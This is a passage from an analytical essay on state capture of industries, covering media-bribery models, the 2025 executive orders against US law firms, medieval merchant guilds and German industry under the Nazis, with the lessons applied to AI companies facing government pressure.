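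The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* explains why this is better than counting viewers. If two channels have ten million viewers each, but one channel's viewers get all their news from it while the other's also read newspapers, a politician gains much more by capturing the first. The essay also points out that ordinary merger reviews can miss the danger of capture. A newspaper and a television news channel hardly compete on price, so a merger between them looks harmless to a regulator concerned with prices, but it leaves a government with one fewer owner to win over.

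### When more competition makes silence cheaper

Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, accept much of Besley and Prat's model but reject its conclusion that more outlets always help. Competition makes each outlet smaller and less profitable, and a less profitable outlet may be more willing to give up its independence for political money. They change the model in two ways to allow for this.

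The original model assumes that a single report reaches every voter. In the new version, only a fraction *α* of voters follow politics, and these voters will find any outlet that reports the scandal. The others choose an outlet for its sport or gossip and hear about the scandal only if that outlet reports it. The politician wins if at least half the voters don't find out. If fewer than half the voters follow politics, the politician may not need to buy every outlet.

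The other change is that an outlet's profit equals its audience raised to the power *δ* (delta). When *δ* is greater than 1, profit rises more than proportionally with audience. With *δ* = 2, for example, doubling the audience quadruples the profit. Trombetta and Rossignoli show that the way advertisers buy space can produce this pattern.

In their example, 40% of voters follow politics, *δ* is 2, re-election is worth 1, the total audience is 1, and there is no transaction cost.

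With five outlets, the 60% of voters who don't follow politics split evenly, so each outlet has 12% of all voters. If one outlet published, it would inform those 12% and the 40% who follow politics, for a total of 52%. That is enough to remove the politician, so the politician has to silence all five. An outlet that stays silent makes a profit of 0.12², or 0.0144. If it alone published, it would make 0.52², or 0.2704. The politician would have to pay each outlet the difference, 0.256, or 1.28 for all five. That is more than re-election is worth, so the scandal comes out.

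With six outlets, each has 10% of voters. One free outlet would inform 10% plus 40%, or exactly half. The model assumes that the politician survives a tie, so the politician can leave one outlet free and buy the other five. The free outlet already attracts everyone who follows politics, so a second outlet that published would share them. Its audience would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and its profit 0.09, compared with 0.01 if it stayed silent. Buying silence now costs 0.08 per outlet, or 0.40 for all five, which the politician can easily afford.

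The same formula gives these costs for other numbers of outlets:

| Outlets | Outlets left free | Price of one outlet's silence | Total cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Captured |
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Captured |
| 4 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.12 | Scandal published |
| 5 | 0 | 0.256 | 1.28 | Scandal published |
| 6 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Captured |
| 12 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.31 | Captured |
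| 60 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.10 | Captured |

In this example, only markets with four or five outlets are safe. As the number of outlets grows without limit, the total cost of capture falls towards zero.

This result requires both changes. If the politician had to silence every outlet in a market of twelve, any outlet that refused would gain everyone who follows politics, and the total cost would be 2.4 instead of 0.31. If profits rose only in proportion to audience, the politician could still leave some outlets free, but the total cost would approach 2 rather than zero as the number of outlets grew.

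Trombetta and Rossignoli also model outlets of different sizes and find that buying many small ones costs less than buying a few big ones with the same combined influence. This result formalizes the argument that integrated giants are harder to capture than a fragmented industry.

### Whether poorer companies really are cheaper

Trombetta and Rossignoli describe their evidence as anecdotal. They cite Cagé, who found that French local newspapers lost nearly 20% of their circulation and around 40% of their revenue when a competitor arrived. They link weak finances to political influence by quoting a 2015 report on Bulgaria by the American nonprofit IREX. Most traditional media there were losing money, public institutions were the biggest advertisers, and every government had media support, whatever its party. They also cite research on Italian towns, where the arrival of newspapers made incumbents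 more likely to win re-election. This contradicts Besley and Prat's prediction, but it might also mean that informed voters kept politicians who had done well.

A study of American newspapers between 1870 and 1910 found that competition reduced their political bias, though Trombetta and Rossignoli note that the bias may not have come from capture.

Peru supports the point about finances, since the indebted channels took bribes and *El Comercio* did not. The government also left some outlets free, as Trombetta and Rossignoli expect, but one of them then brought it down. Within weeks, people who didn't follow politics heard about the scandal from neighbours or screens in the street, and outlets that had accepted bribes changed course as the story spread. Trombetta and Rossignoli's model allows for neither. When news can spread like this, leaving even a small outlet free is dangerous for a politician,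 so Besley and Prat's assumption that the politician must silence every outlet becomes more realistic.

### Which assumptions hold for AI companies

Both models are about the press, but a government could make a similar demand of AI companies, such as that every chatbot avoid a damaging subject. How well having many companies would protect the public then depends on whether several of the models' assumptions hold for AI.

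Besley and Prat assume that one honest source informs everyone. But many people might each rely on a single chatbot. A small company that refused to cooperate would then inform only its own users, and the government could ignore it, which is closer to Trombetta and Rossignoli's version. However, if journalists noticed that one chatbot answered a question all the others avoided, its answer could reach everyone, as Channel N's tape did.

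Having many companies makes an industry expensive to capture only if a company that refuses also gains from being the only one to do so. An AI company would attract customers by refusing only if they knew about the refusal and cared. Secrecy kept telegraph customers from rewarding Western Union for a refusal. In Besley and Prat's terms, secrecy reduces this gain, *a*. With six companies and a transaction cost of 2, a fall in *a* from 10 to 1 would cut the total cost of buying their silence from 120 to 12. A state can therefore buy compliance with a secret demand cheaply even in a crowded market.

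The point about owners with other businesses readily applies to AI. A government has more ways to reward an integrated AI company without paying it than it has to reward an independent model developer, unless the developer depends on government contracts.

It is less clear that profits in AI rise more than proportionally with the number of users. Training a leading model is enormously expensive, but the developer has already paid for it whether or not it refuses the government, so the expense doesn't change what it would earn by refusing. Profits would have to rise faster than usage for some other reason, perhaps because a larger service can run its chips more efficiently. If a developer is running out of money, though, a government contract might keep it in business when a few extra customers would not.

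Both models also assume that the government pays for what it wants. But it could use threats instead, and a threat that works may cost almost nothing, so the total cost needn't rise with the number of companies. A government can also pressure companies one at a time, as the Trump administration did with American law firms in 2025.

### When the state needs only one supplier

Many of the things a state might want from AI companies, unlike silence, don't require every company to cooperate. A state that wants a capable model for its army or police usually needs only one company to agree, so Besley and Prat's result no longer applies. A company that refuses has no holdup power if a competitor can do the same work. Montesinos could buy Peruvian politicians cheaply for the same reason, since more of them were for sale than he needed.

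The government then pays the lowest price that any capable company will accept, instead of the sum of all their prices. Suppose, for illustration, that each company's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40. The expected lowest price among *n* companies is 40/(*n* + 1), which is 20 with one company, 8 with four and about 5.7 with six. Winning over all six would cost 120 on average. Adding companies makes it more expensive to silence the whole industry but cheaper to find one willing supplier.

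This assumes that the companies are interchangeable. If only one of them can build the model the government wants, that company has as much holdup power as a Peruvian television channel. The same is true of the only capable supplier in any layer of a vertically separated industry.

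## American law firms under executive orders in 2025

Peru's government had to pay the owner of every important television channel to keep a scandal off the air. The American legal industry has far more companies, but when the Trump administration put pressure on it in 2025, nine of the world's wealthiest law firms promised a combined $940 million of free legal work to avoid being punished.

Corporate law in the United States is very fragmented. The hundred highest-earning firms took in more than $150 billion in 2024, and the largest, Kirkland & Ellis, earned less than 6% of that. The firms were also wealthy, served mostly private clients and employed some of the country's best litigators. If these traits were enough to resist a state, law firms should have been able to do so more easily than most industries.

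### What the orders threatened

Between 6 March and 9 April 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against five firms with ties to people he considered enemies. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Susman Godfrey had sued Fox News on behalf of Dominion, the voting-machine maker that Trump accused of rigging the 2020 election. WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Paul Weiss had each employed a lawyer who had investigated him.

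The orders threatened to revoke the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to government buildings and cancel their clients' government contracts (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, 2026). They would also have required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*).

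The threat to clients was probably the most dangerous to the firms, because a client could escape it by hiring another firm. Perkins Coie told the court that its 15 largest clients, which supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue, all held government contracts or competed for them. Foster and Arnold judged a company's independence by the share of its sales that went to the government. By that measure, these law firms would have looked almost completely independent, even though many of their clients were not.

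### Nine settlements and four lawsuits

Paul Weiss settled six days after Trump signed an executive order against it, and he withdrew the order. The other eight firms that settled had not received orders, though some faced federal inquiries into their diversity hiring, which the deals resolved. The four other firms that received orders sued.

| Firm | Known mainly for | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
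| Paul Weiss | Litigation, private equity deals | Settled 20 March, $40 million |
| Skadden | Mergers | Settled 28 March, $100 million |
| Willkie Farr | Private equity and investment funds | Settled 1 April, $100 million |
| Milbank | Finance | Settled 2 April, $100 million |
| Kirkland & Ellis | Private equity deals | Settled 11 April, $125 million |
| Latham & Watkins | Deals and finance | Settled 11 April, $125 million |
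| Simpson Thacher | Private equity deals | Settled 11 April, $125 million |
| A&O Shearman | Finance | Settled 11 April, $125 million |
| Cadwalader | Finance | Settled 11 April, $100 million |
| Perkins Coie | Technology clients, litigation | Sued, won 2 May |
| Jenner & Block | Litigation | Sued, won 23 May |
| WilmerHale | Litigation, regulation | Sued, won 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey | Litigation only | Sued, won 27 June |

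Four different judges, two of them appointed by George W. Bush, heard the cases and found the orders unconstitutional. In the Perkins Coie case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called the order "an unprecedented attack" on the independence of lawyers. Judge Loren AliKhan found that the Susman Godfrey order violated the First and Fifth Amendments and wrote that it "hangs like the sword of Damocles over the firm", according to ABA Journal's *Judge says Trump executive order cuts Susman off at the knees*.

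A judge temporarily blocked much of the Perkins Coie order the day after the firm sued, and by the end of 28 March two more judges had done the same for Jenner and WilmerHale. Seven of the nine firms that settled did so after that, so they knew judges were willing to block the orders.

On 2 March 2026 the government told the appeals court that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. Three judges heard the appeals on 14 May. The government focused on security clearances, arguing that courts have no authority to review the president's decisions about them. A lawyer who followed the hearing thought the clearance provisions had one of the better chances of being revived. In late July the four firms were still waiting for a ruling, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's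 *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*.

### Which firms settled

The firms that settled were not all larger than the firms that sued. Kirkland and Latham, the two American firms with the highest revenue, both settled, and Kirkland's 2024 revenue of about $8.8 billion was several times that of any firm that sued. But Cadwalader also settled, and it was much smaller than Perkins Coie or WilmerHale, which both sued.

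The firms that settled differ more clearly from those that sued in the type of work they do. The firms that settled earn much of their money from mergers, private equity and finance, while three of the four that sued are best known for litigation. A merger often needs approval from federal regulators, and a company seeking that approval won't want lawyers whom officials refuse to meet. The company can also easily hire another firm for its next deal, whereas changing lawyers in the middle of a lawsuit is slow and expensive. A litigation firm would also make a poor impression on clients who hire it to fight in court if it gave up its own case.

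Thirteen firms are a small sample, though, and Trump chose whom to attack. He began with firms that had worked against him or employed people who had, so they may have been more willing than most to oppose him anyway. A firm with an order against it also had an obvious legal injury to sue over, while a firm that only feared an order might have had trouble getting a court to hear its case.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gives a simpler explanation. He thinks the leaders of the settling firms had come to see their job as maximising the firm's wealth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Reflections on Lawyering* agrees, and adds that these firms had far more money and legal expertise to fight with than some of the other institutions Trump attacked. The point about resources is persuasive, but the wish to make money doesn't explain why only some firms settled, since the firms that sued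 have it too. The difference may be that a deal-making firm had more business to lose by fighting.

### Why the firms didn't fight together

Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, explained his decision in an email to the firm in March 2025. Paul Weiss had prepared to sue, but he concluded that winning might not save it, because clients would still think it was out of favour with the administration. He wrote that he had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but some were trying to take its clients and recruit its lawyers.

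Law firms are unusually vulnerable to such orders because their main assets are their lawyers, and American ethics rules forbid firms from binding lawyers with noncompete agreements. A worried partner can therefore move to a rival and take clients along. Clients and partners can still leave even if a court stops the government from enforcing an order.

Each firm also had a reason to let another firm fight, because a win for Perkins Coie would set a precedent that helped every firm, including those that had spent no money and angered no one. *Targeting of law firms and lawyers under the second Trump administration* reports that more than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the 20 largest by revenue did. Signing cost almost no money, but it let the White House see which firms had signed. Google, Microsoft and Facebook had signed briefs for Apple in 2016, when the government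 wasn't threatening the customers of companies that opposed it.

Large firms could act together when they settled. The White House announced its deals with Kirkland, Latham, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman at the same time and on the same terms.

The profession later found a safer way to resist jointly, without any individual firm having to be a plaintiff. In June 2025 the American Bar Association (ABA), which has members at all of the 100 largest firms, sued over what it calls a policy of intimidating law firms. The suit names dozens of federal agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Bar Association v. Executive Office of the President*. On 31 March 2026 a judge let the case proceed because the ABA had plausibly alleged "a realistic threat of sanctions", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ABA's Trump 'Law Firm Intimidation' Suit Gets Greenlight*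 (2026). The ruling suggests that lawyers who only fear an order may be able to sue, though most of the firms that settled had done so almost a year earlier.

### What settling bought

The deals protected the firms from the orders at a price they could afford. Kirkland's $125 million was about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue, and the firm can pay in lawyers' time. *Big Law sold out to save itself*, a November 2026 newsletter by Marc Elias, a Democratic election lawyer who opposes the deals, cites reports that Kirkland had by then given federal agencies nearly $12 million of free work. That covered more than 6,400 hours, which values its lawyers' time at up to about $1,850 an hour. Kirkland estimated it had done another $18.7 million of work for outside clients, in causes Trump had listed. In a letter to Democratic lawmakers, Kirkland & Ellis (2025) said it was still "comfortable with the Agreement".

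The texts of the deals were still secret in October 2026, so outsiders didn't know exactly what the firms had promised. The Knight First Amendment Institute had filed a request for them. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, the firms told lawmakers that their free work would go to charitable causes, while the administration boasted that it could have them work directly for the government. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Law Firm Deals at Issue as Watchdog Sues DOJ for Details* reported that at least four of the firms were later asked to do legal work for the Commerce Department. A company that settles on vague terms has little protection if the government later asks for more.

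The ABA's lawsuit caused new trouble between the firms and the administration in July 2026. The ABA wanted communications involving Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. The Justice Department responded by subpoenaing 14 firms, including all nine that had settled, for their own communications with him. It also ordered the firms' leaders to testify. The department says the ABA should get the information from its own members rather than from a presidential adviser. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, quotes a New York Times report that some of the firms still feared an executive order if they resisted the subpoenas, more than a year after the settlements.

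Some firms also lost business because they settled. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, or planned to give more work to firms that had fought. Several prominent litigators left Paul Weiss to start their own firm. The firms that settled still survived, and Masnick mentions the legal commentator David Lat's view that they hadn't fared so badly. Perkins Coie also survived, and has since merged with Ashurst, an international firm.

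The government gained more than free work. Karp used to give free legal advice to Norm Eisen, a lawyer who has led many challenges to Trump, and was one of the first people Eisen called for help, according to a New York Times report cited in Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026).

Small firms have filled part of the gap. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* describes them as less fearful of retribution and as handling an outsize share of cases against the administration. A government must intimidate nearly every capable firm to leave its opponents without lawyers, and the industry's fragmentation made that very hard. The government needed only a few firms to agree to provide free help at the Commerce Department, and enough did.

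### The merchant guild

The economists Greif, Milgrom and Weingast studied a similar problem in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994). Medieval rulers wanted foreign merchants to come and trade so they could tax them. But once the merchants arrived, a ruler could seize their goods or leave them unprotected. The economists asked when the merchants' threat never to return would be enough to deter him.

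Suppose ten merchants visit a city and pay the ruler tolls of 100 a year in total. The tenth adds little, because the other nine could serve most of the same customers. With *x* merchants, let the tolls be 100 − (10 − *x*)², so nine merchants bring in 99 and eight bring in 96. The ruler can seize goods worth 40 from any merchant, and values an income of 1 a year forever at 10 today. If only the victims stay away afterwards, the ruler's choices look like this:

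| Merchants robbed | Goods seized | Tolls lost each year | Value of those tolls today | Ruler's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 120 | 9 | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | 160 | 16 | 160 | 0 |

The ruler does best by robbing two merchants and leaving the rest alone. But if all ten would leave for good in response, the ruler would lose 1,000 in tolls to gain 80, and so wouldn't rob anyone.

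The other eight have good reasons to stay. Suppose the merchants' combined profit equals the tolls and they share it equally, so that each of the ten normally earns 10. A merchant who defies the boycott alone has the whole city as customers and earns 19. The ruler can also believably promise not to rob this merchant, since seizing goods worth 40 would cost the ruler 190 in tolls. More merchants return for the same reason. The promise is still believable with eight back, because robbing one of them would cost 50 in tolls. With nine back it would cost only 30, less than the goods are worth, so the ninth stays away. By then the boycott has collapsed, and robbing two merchants has left the ruler 40 better off.

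Greif and his co-authors conclude that merchants needed an organisation that could both call a boycott and punish members who broke it. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an alliance of mostly German trading towns, placed an embargo on Bruges and threatened to permanently exclude anyone who defied it. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to keep trading. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

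The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that merchant guilds mostly used their power to keep out competitors, often through monopolies that rulers granted in return for money and support. An organisation that can enforce a boycott against a ruler can also enforce one against its customers.

### How well the model fits the law firms

The model explains why each firm was vulnerable on its own. Trump could attack a few firms without losing anything he valued, and their rivals stood to gain from the attack, like the merchant who earns 19. The ABA could sue on behalf of its members, but it couldn't punish a firm for settling or for taking clients from a firm he had targeted.

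A boycott would have done the law firms little good, however. The merchants had leverage because the ruler wanted their trade, whereas the administration mainly wanted these firms to stop helping its opponents. The government would hardly have suffered if all the firms had refused to deal with it. A guild of law firms would have needed different rules, such as requiring members not to settle, not to recruit from a firm under attack, and to contribute to that firm's costs.

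In the model, the ruler also leaves the remaining merchants alone because robbing them isn't worth it. But in 2025, the attacks on five firms frightened eight others into pledging $900 million of the $940 million total pledged. A public threat can therefore be much more profitable than it is in the model, since the state doesn't have to carry it out against everyone.

The largest difference is that Perkins Coie could take its complaint against the government to an independent judge, which a medieval merchant usually could not do. This let the firm win without the support of the largest firms. The four lawsuits are strong evidence that courts can provide some of the protection a guild provided. If the government had controlled the judges, as Montesinos controlled many of Peru's, the same four firms would probably have had to settle or close.

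### What AI companies could agree to

AI companies have leverage that the law firms lacked, because governments badly want their products. If every capable developer refused to build, say, a system for watching political opponents, they could stop the project. The few leading developers would also find it easier to coordinate than hundreds of law firms would. But any company that abandoned the joint refusal could win the contract, and when the Pentagon moved work away from Anthropic in 2026, competitors were available to do it. Splitting the industry into more companies would increase the number that might defect.

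Companies that tried to resist the government together would soon run into antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds as illegal regardless of their purpose. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, whom the city paid to defend poor people, refused new cases until it raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing, even though the boycott was also a way of petitioning the government. In 1982, the Court had protected a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi because the civil rights activists behind it wanted equal treatment and had no business interest. AI companies that jointly refused a surveillance contract would fall between these two cases, because they would be commercial competitors with a political objective.

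Promises not to poach a targeted company's customers and staff would be even riskier. Paul Weiss most needed these promises from its rivals, but competitors that divide up customers or agree not to hire from one another can face criminal charges. In 2010 the Justice Department made six technology companies, including Apple and Google, end agreements not to approach each other's employees.

Other kinds of joint action are much safer. Competitors can generally lobby together, sign the same brief or sue through a trade association, as the ABA's members did. Each company can also announce its own limits and keep to them without an agreement, but then nobody can punish it for abandoning them. Congress could create an exemption for joint refusals on stated grounds, such as illegal surveillance, but it would have to keep companies from using the exemption to raise prices.

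The law currently gives more protection to companies that combine at the state's request than to companies that combine against it. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, so an administration facing a boycott could investigate the companies behind it.

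Courts may also help AI companies less than they helped the law firms. In September 2026, a divided panel of the appeals court that heard the law firms' cases ruled that the Pentagon could cite national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. A national security argument is more plausible for advanced AI than for a law firm's choice of clients.

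## German industry under the Nazi government

The four law firms that fought the Trump administration could take their complaints to independent judges. German companies lost that protection soon after Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. German industry was also highly concentrated, so it has become the main historical example for people who think an authoritarian state can harness a few large companies more easily than many small ones.

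The example raises two questions that people often treat as one: whether concentration helped Hitler take power, and whether large companies resisted him less than small ones once he ruled without independent courts. The answers could differ, since a company might oppose a dictator's rise and then obey him.

### Cartels and giants before Hitler

German industry had long been less competitive than its number of companies suggested, because many of them belonged to cartels, which are groups of independent companies that agree to fix prices or divide up a market. American courts were striking down such agreements in the 1890s, but Germany's highest court upheld them. *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023) cites an estimate that Germany had 4 cartel agreements in 1865, 300 in 1900 and 2,100 in 1930.

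In the 1920s many companies went further and merged. Bayer, BASF, Hoechst and other chemical companies had been pooling their profits for years, and in 1925 they became a single company, IG Farben. A year later several steelmakers formed Vereinigte Stahlwerke, which made about two-fifths of Germany's steel.

### Why concentration might help a dictator

Franz Neumann, a German labour lawyer who fled the country in 1933, gave an early version of the argument in *Behemoth* (1942). He thought concentration weakens the rule of law. When hundreds of companies compete, a government has to regulate them through general rules, which an independent judge can apply equally to all of them. But if one company makes up a whole industry, a rule for the industry is in practice an order to that company, and the government may as well command it directly.

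Neumann also thought that monopolies needed an authoritarian state to suppress trade unions and protect their profits. He described Nazi Germany as four groups (the party, the army, the civil service and big business) that bargained with one another over power. In his account, Hitler partnered with the giant firms more than he captured them.

Crane, a law professor, puts more weight on Hitler's weak position in early 1933. The Nazis held only three of eleven cabinet posts and didn't yet control the army or the civil service. On 20 February Hitler met several dozen leading industrialists, and the meeting raised three million Reichsmarks for his party. A week later Farben gave 400,000. Crane calls this a "Faustian bargain", in which the companies supported the regime and the regime protected their monopoly profits. He argues that small companies would have struggled to make the same deal. Each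 had little to offer, and the government could have promised one of them lasting monopoly profits only by suppressing its many competitors.

Capturing a giant also gave the government a nationwide organisation. Farben had about 120,000 employees and owned several newspapers. Once its managers decided to cooperate, they could remove Jewish colleagues, spread propaganda and prepare for rearmament throughout the chemical industry. Crane thinks Hitler arguably controlled industry before he controlled the army, which swore an oath to him in August 1934.

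### Why the Allies broke up IG Farben

The American government accepted a version of this argument during the war. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote that the Nazis had used cartels as instruments of government. The Potsdam Agreement of August 1945 committed the Allies to ending Germany's "excessive concentration of economic power". The American occupation authorities set up a Decartelization Branch, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak.

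The branch wanted to destroy Germany's capacity for war, and it believed that political democracy couldn't last without economic competition. In its 1947 report, the branch also noted that concentration had helped the Nazis administer the economy, because a government in a war economy gains a great deal from dealing with a few large organisations that already have detailed information about production. Forethought makes the same point about limited attention in its discussion of AGI projects.

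The branch named another 70 companies and cartels as possible targets, but the breakup of Farben was its only major success. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, cared more about economic recovery than breaking up companies. Many of the officials around him came from American industry, Britain and France gave little support, and the US government increasingly wanted a strong West Germany as a barrier against the Soviet Union. Farben became Bayer, Hoechst, BASF and six smaller companies in 1952. The Allies dealt with the big banks and steel companies separately, and many of the pieces had merged again by the mid-1960s. West Germany still remained a democracy, which suggests that breaking up giants wasn't essential to preserving democracy there.

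### How antimonopoly writers use the case

The German example had more effect on American law than on German industry. In 1950 Congress passed a law tightening the rules on mergers, and both of its main sponsors warned that concentration had led other countries to dictatorship.

The campaign against large technology companies brought the example back into public debate. *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* (Shaxson and Godfrey, 2024) argues that a fusion of economic and political power helped Hitler and Mussolini rise and rule. It presents the breakup of IG Farben as a precedent for breaking up companies such as Google and Amazon, and warns that the same giants are taking control of AI. But its main concern is that companies will dominate governments, and a breakup that prevents this might still leave companies too weak to resist a government.

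The law professor Tim Wu has written that extreme economic concentration creates "conditions ripe for dictatorship", and cites Crane and Diarmuid Jeffreys, who wrote a history of Farben. A critical essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, quotes an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen. He says Jeffreys describes how Farben profited from the Nazis' war and took part in the Holocaust, and that this doesn't show that concentration brings dictators to power.

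*Fascism and Monopoly* (Crane, 2020) concludes that industrial concentration helped Hitler consolidate power, but that present-day antitrust law would already forbid most of the cartels and mergers involved. Crane therefore doubts that protecting democracy requires much stricter enforcement.

### Whether concentration helped Hitler take power

The evidence that big business backed the Nazis before 1933 is weak. The historian Henry Turner found that most of its political money went to the Nazis' conservative opponents, and that most business leaders supported Paul von Hindenburg against Hitler in the 1932 presidential election. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen, who gave Hitler money in 1923, was an exception. Hitler had more support among small businessmen, who felt trapped between the cartels and the trade unions. Industrial concentration may therefore have helped him by angering small businessmen,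 but that isn't evidence about how easily a state can capture large companies.

The case that industrialists' money helped Hitler is stronger for the months after his appointment as chancellor. They donated when the Nazi party was short of funds and facing an election on 5 March 1933. Raising the money took one meeting, because a few dozen men could pledge funds on behalf of much of German industry. But Hitler already controlled part of the police and had a mass movement behind him, and nobody can say whether he would have failed without the donations.

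Other countries give a further reason for doubt. *Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane, 2018) notes that the American companies General Motors, U.S. Steel and Standard Oil were each larger than Farben. Britain also had many cartels in the 1930s. Both countries stayed democratic, so concentration alone doesn't produce a dictatorship, though it may make one easier to establish where democracy is already failing.

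### IG Farben's fuel contract

The government treated Farben generously at first. In the 1920s Farben had spent heavily on a process for turning coal into petrol at its Leuna works. Then the world price of oil collapsed, and the petrol cost far more to make than it could sell for. The Nazis wanted fuel that an enemy's navy couldn't cut off.

In a contract signed on 14 December 1933, Farben agreed to more than triple Leuna's capacity, to 350,000 tons a year. In return, the state guaranteed for ten years a price that covered production costs, including depreciation, and a 5% return on invested capital. Any profit above that went to the state.

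Suppose, to simplify, that a plant cost 100 million marks to build and 50 million a year to run, including depreciation. The state then guarantees Farben revenue of 55 million a year. If the petrol sells for 40 million, the state pays Farben the missing 15 million. If it sells for 65 million, the state keeps the extra 10 million.

Farben bargained well because it had the technology and engineers, and the government had no comparable supplier. But the contract also tied a large investment to the state's military plans, and Farben's cooperation grew much deeper over the following years. It used the forced labour of concentration camp prisoners to build a synthetic rubber factory at Auschwitz. After the war, an American court at Nuremberg convicted some of its executives of enslavement and plunder.

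### The seizure of Junkers

Hugo Junkers, an engineer in Dessau, owned Germany's best-known aircraft company. It was important but not large, since the whole German aircraft industry had only about 4,000 employees at the start of 1933. Junkers had nearly gone bankrupt in 1932 and had long depended on government orders and subsidies.

The new Air Ministry wanted Hugo Junkers's aircraft factories for a secret air force, but Junkers, an elderly liberal, didn't want to give them up. Officials threatened to prosecute him for treason. He signed over his patents in June 1933 and a majority of the shares in his main companies in October. The government banished him from Dessau, and he died in February 1935 during negotiations over his remaining shares.

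Junkers fared far worse than Farben, but size is only one possible reason. Farben wanted its contract, while Hugo Junkers refused what the state asked. He was also his company's only owner, so the police had only one person to threaten. Farben had 140,000 shareholders, and arresting any one of them would have achieved nothing, though the government could still have threatened its managers.

### The steel companies and the Reichswerke

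By 1937 the government was confronting much larger companies. Hermann Göring, who ran the Four Year Plan to prepare Germany for war, wanted the steel industry to use low-grade iron ore from around Salzgitter instead of imports. Most steelmakers thought the ore was too expensive to process and feared that new furnaces would leave them with too much capacity. In July Göring announced that the state would take over the ore fields and build its own steelworks, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring.

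Ernst Poensgen, the head of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, tried to organise a joint protest. He drafted a memorandum against the plan and called the leading steelmakers together in August to approve it. Göring's agents had been listening to the executives' telephone calls. Before the meeting, Göring sent individual executives telegrams that treated the protest as sabotage and warned them not to sign. He also reportedly offered new armaments orders to Krupp, a large steel and arms maker. Krupp and several others backed out, and the protest collapsed. At least one steelmaker, Hermann Röchling, had favoured using German ore from the start.

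Hayes (2009), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, writes that Göring's threat to use the laws against economic sabotage was enough to make the steel companies give up their ore fields, so he didn't have to arrest anyone. Hayes describes the loss as "virtual confiscation". The companies had money, lawyers and products the army badly needed, but no independent court where they could contest the threat. Like the American law firms, they also had rivals who might gain by making a separate deal.

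| Companies | What the state wanted | How it applied pressure | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG Farben, 1933 | Synthetic petrol | Ten-year price and profit guarantee | Agreed on favourable terms |
| Junkers, 1933 | Patents and factories | Threat of a treason trial | Owner lost control |
| Brown-coal companies, 1934 | Money for a new synthetic fuel company, Brabag | Government decree | Paid after objecting |
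| Large steelmakers, 1937 | Ore fields for a state steelworks | Threats of prosecution, offers to individual firms | Lost the ore fields, kept their steelworks |

### How the state organised smaller companies

The regime could also control companies too small for Göring to contact individually. A law of 15 July 1933 let the minister of economics create a compulsory cartel in any industry or force companies outside an existing one to join it. The minister could also stop companies from opening or expanding plants. Some owners welcomed the law because it protected them from competitors that cut prices.

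A decree of November 1936 then made the cartels part of the state's administration. Official business groups kept private registers of each cartel's members and duties, and reported any steps the cartels planned to take in their markets. Through the cartels, the government could set prices and distribute raw materials without negotiating with every company.

The Nazi government grouped companies together by command, without needing to own or merge them. A minister with too many companies to deal with individually can order them to form an organisation and then deal with that. This weakens the argument that the number of companies in a fragmented industry makes it hard for a state to control.

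But existing cartels made this much quicker. Crane thinks the Nazis might have been able to build cartels from nothing, but he concludes that the habit of collusion helped the Nazis more than "bigness" did, since many cartels included scores of small and medium-sized companies. Having many companies therefore protects better against state capture when they are really independent of one another. If AI developers came to rely on a shared body to set their standards or allocate computing power, a government could take over that body no matter how many developers there were.

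### How much freedom companies kept

*The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner, 2006) used government and company archives to show that companies still had "ample scope" to choose what to produce and where to invest, despite rationing and licences. It also found that the state usually respected freedom of contract, even for war-related projects. These findings challenge the impression given by the stories of Junkers and the Reichswerke that companies did whatever the regime demanded.

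Companies sometimes declined a project or held out for better terms. If managers doubted that a plant would be worth anything in peacetime, they might ask for a guaranteed price, or let the state build the plant and lease it from the state. Buchheim and Scherner think the regime accepted this partly because it believed private owners ran factories more efficiently than officials would.

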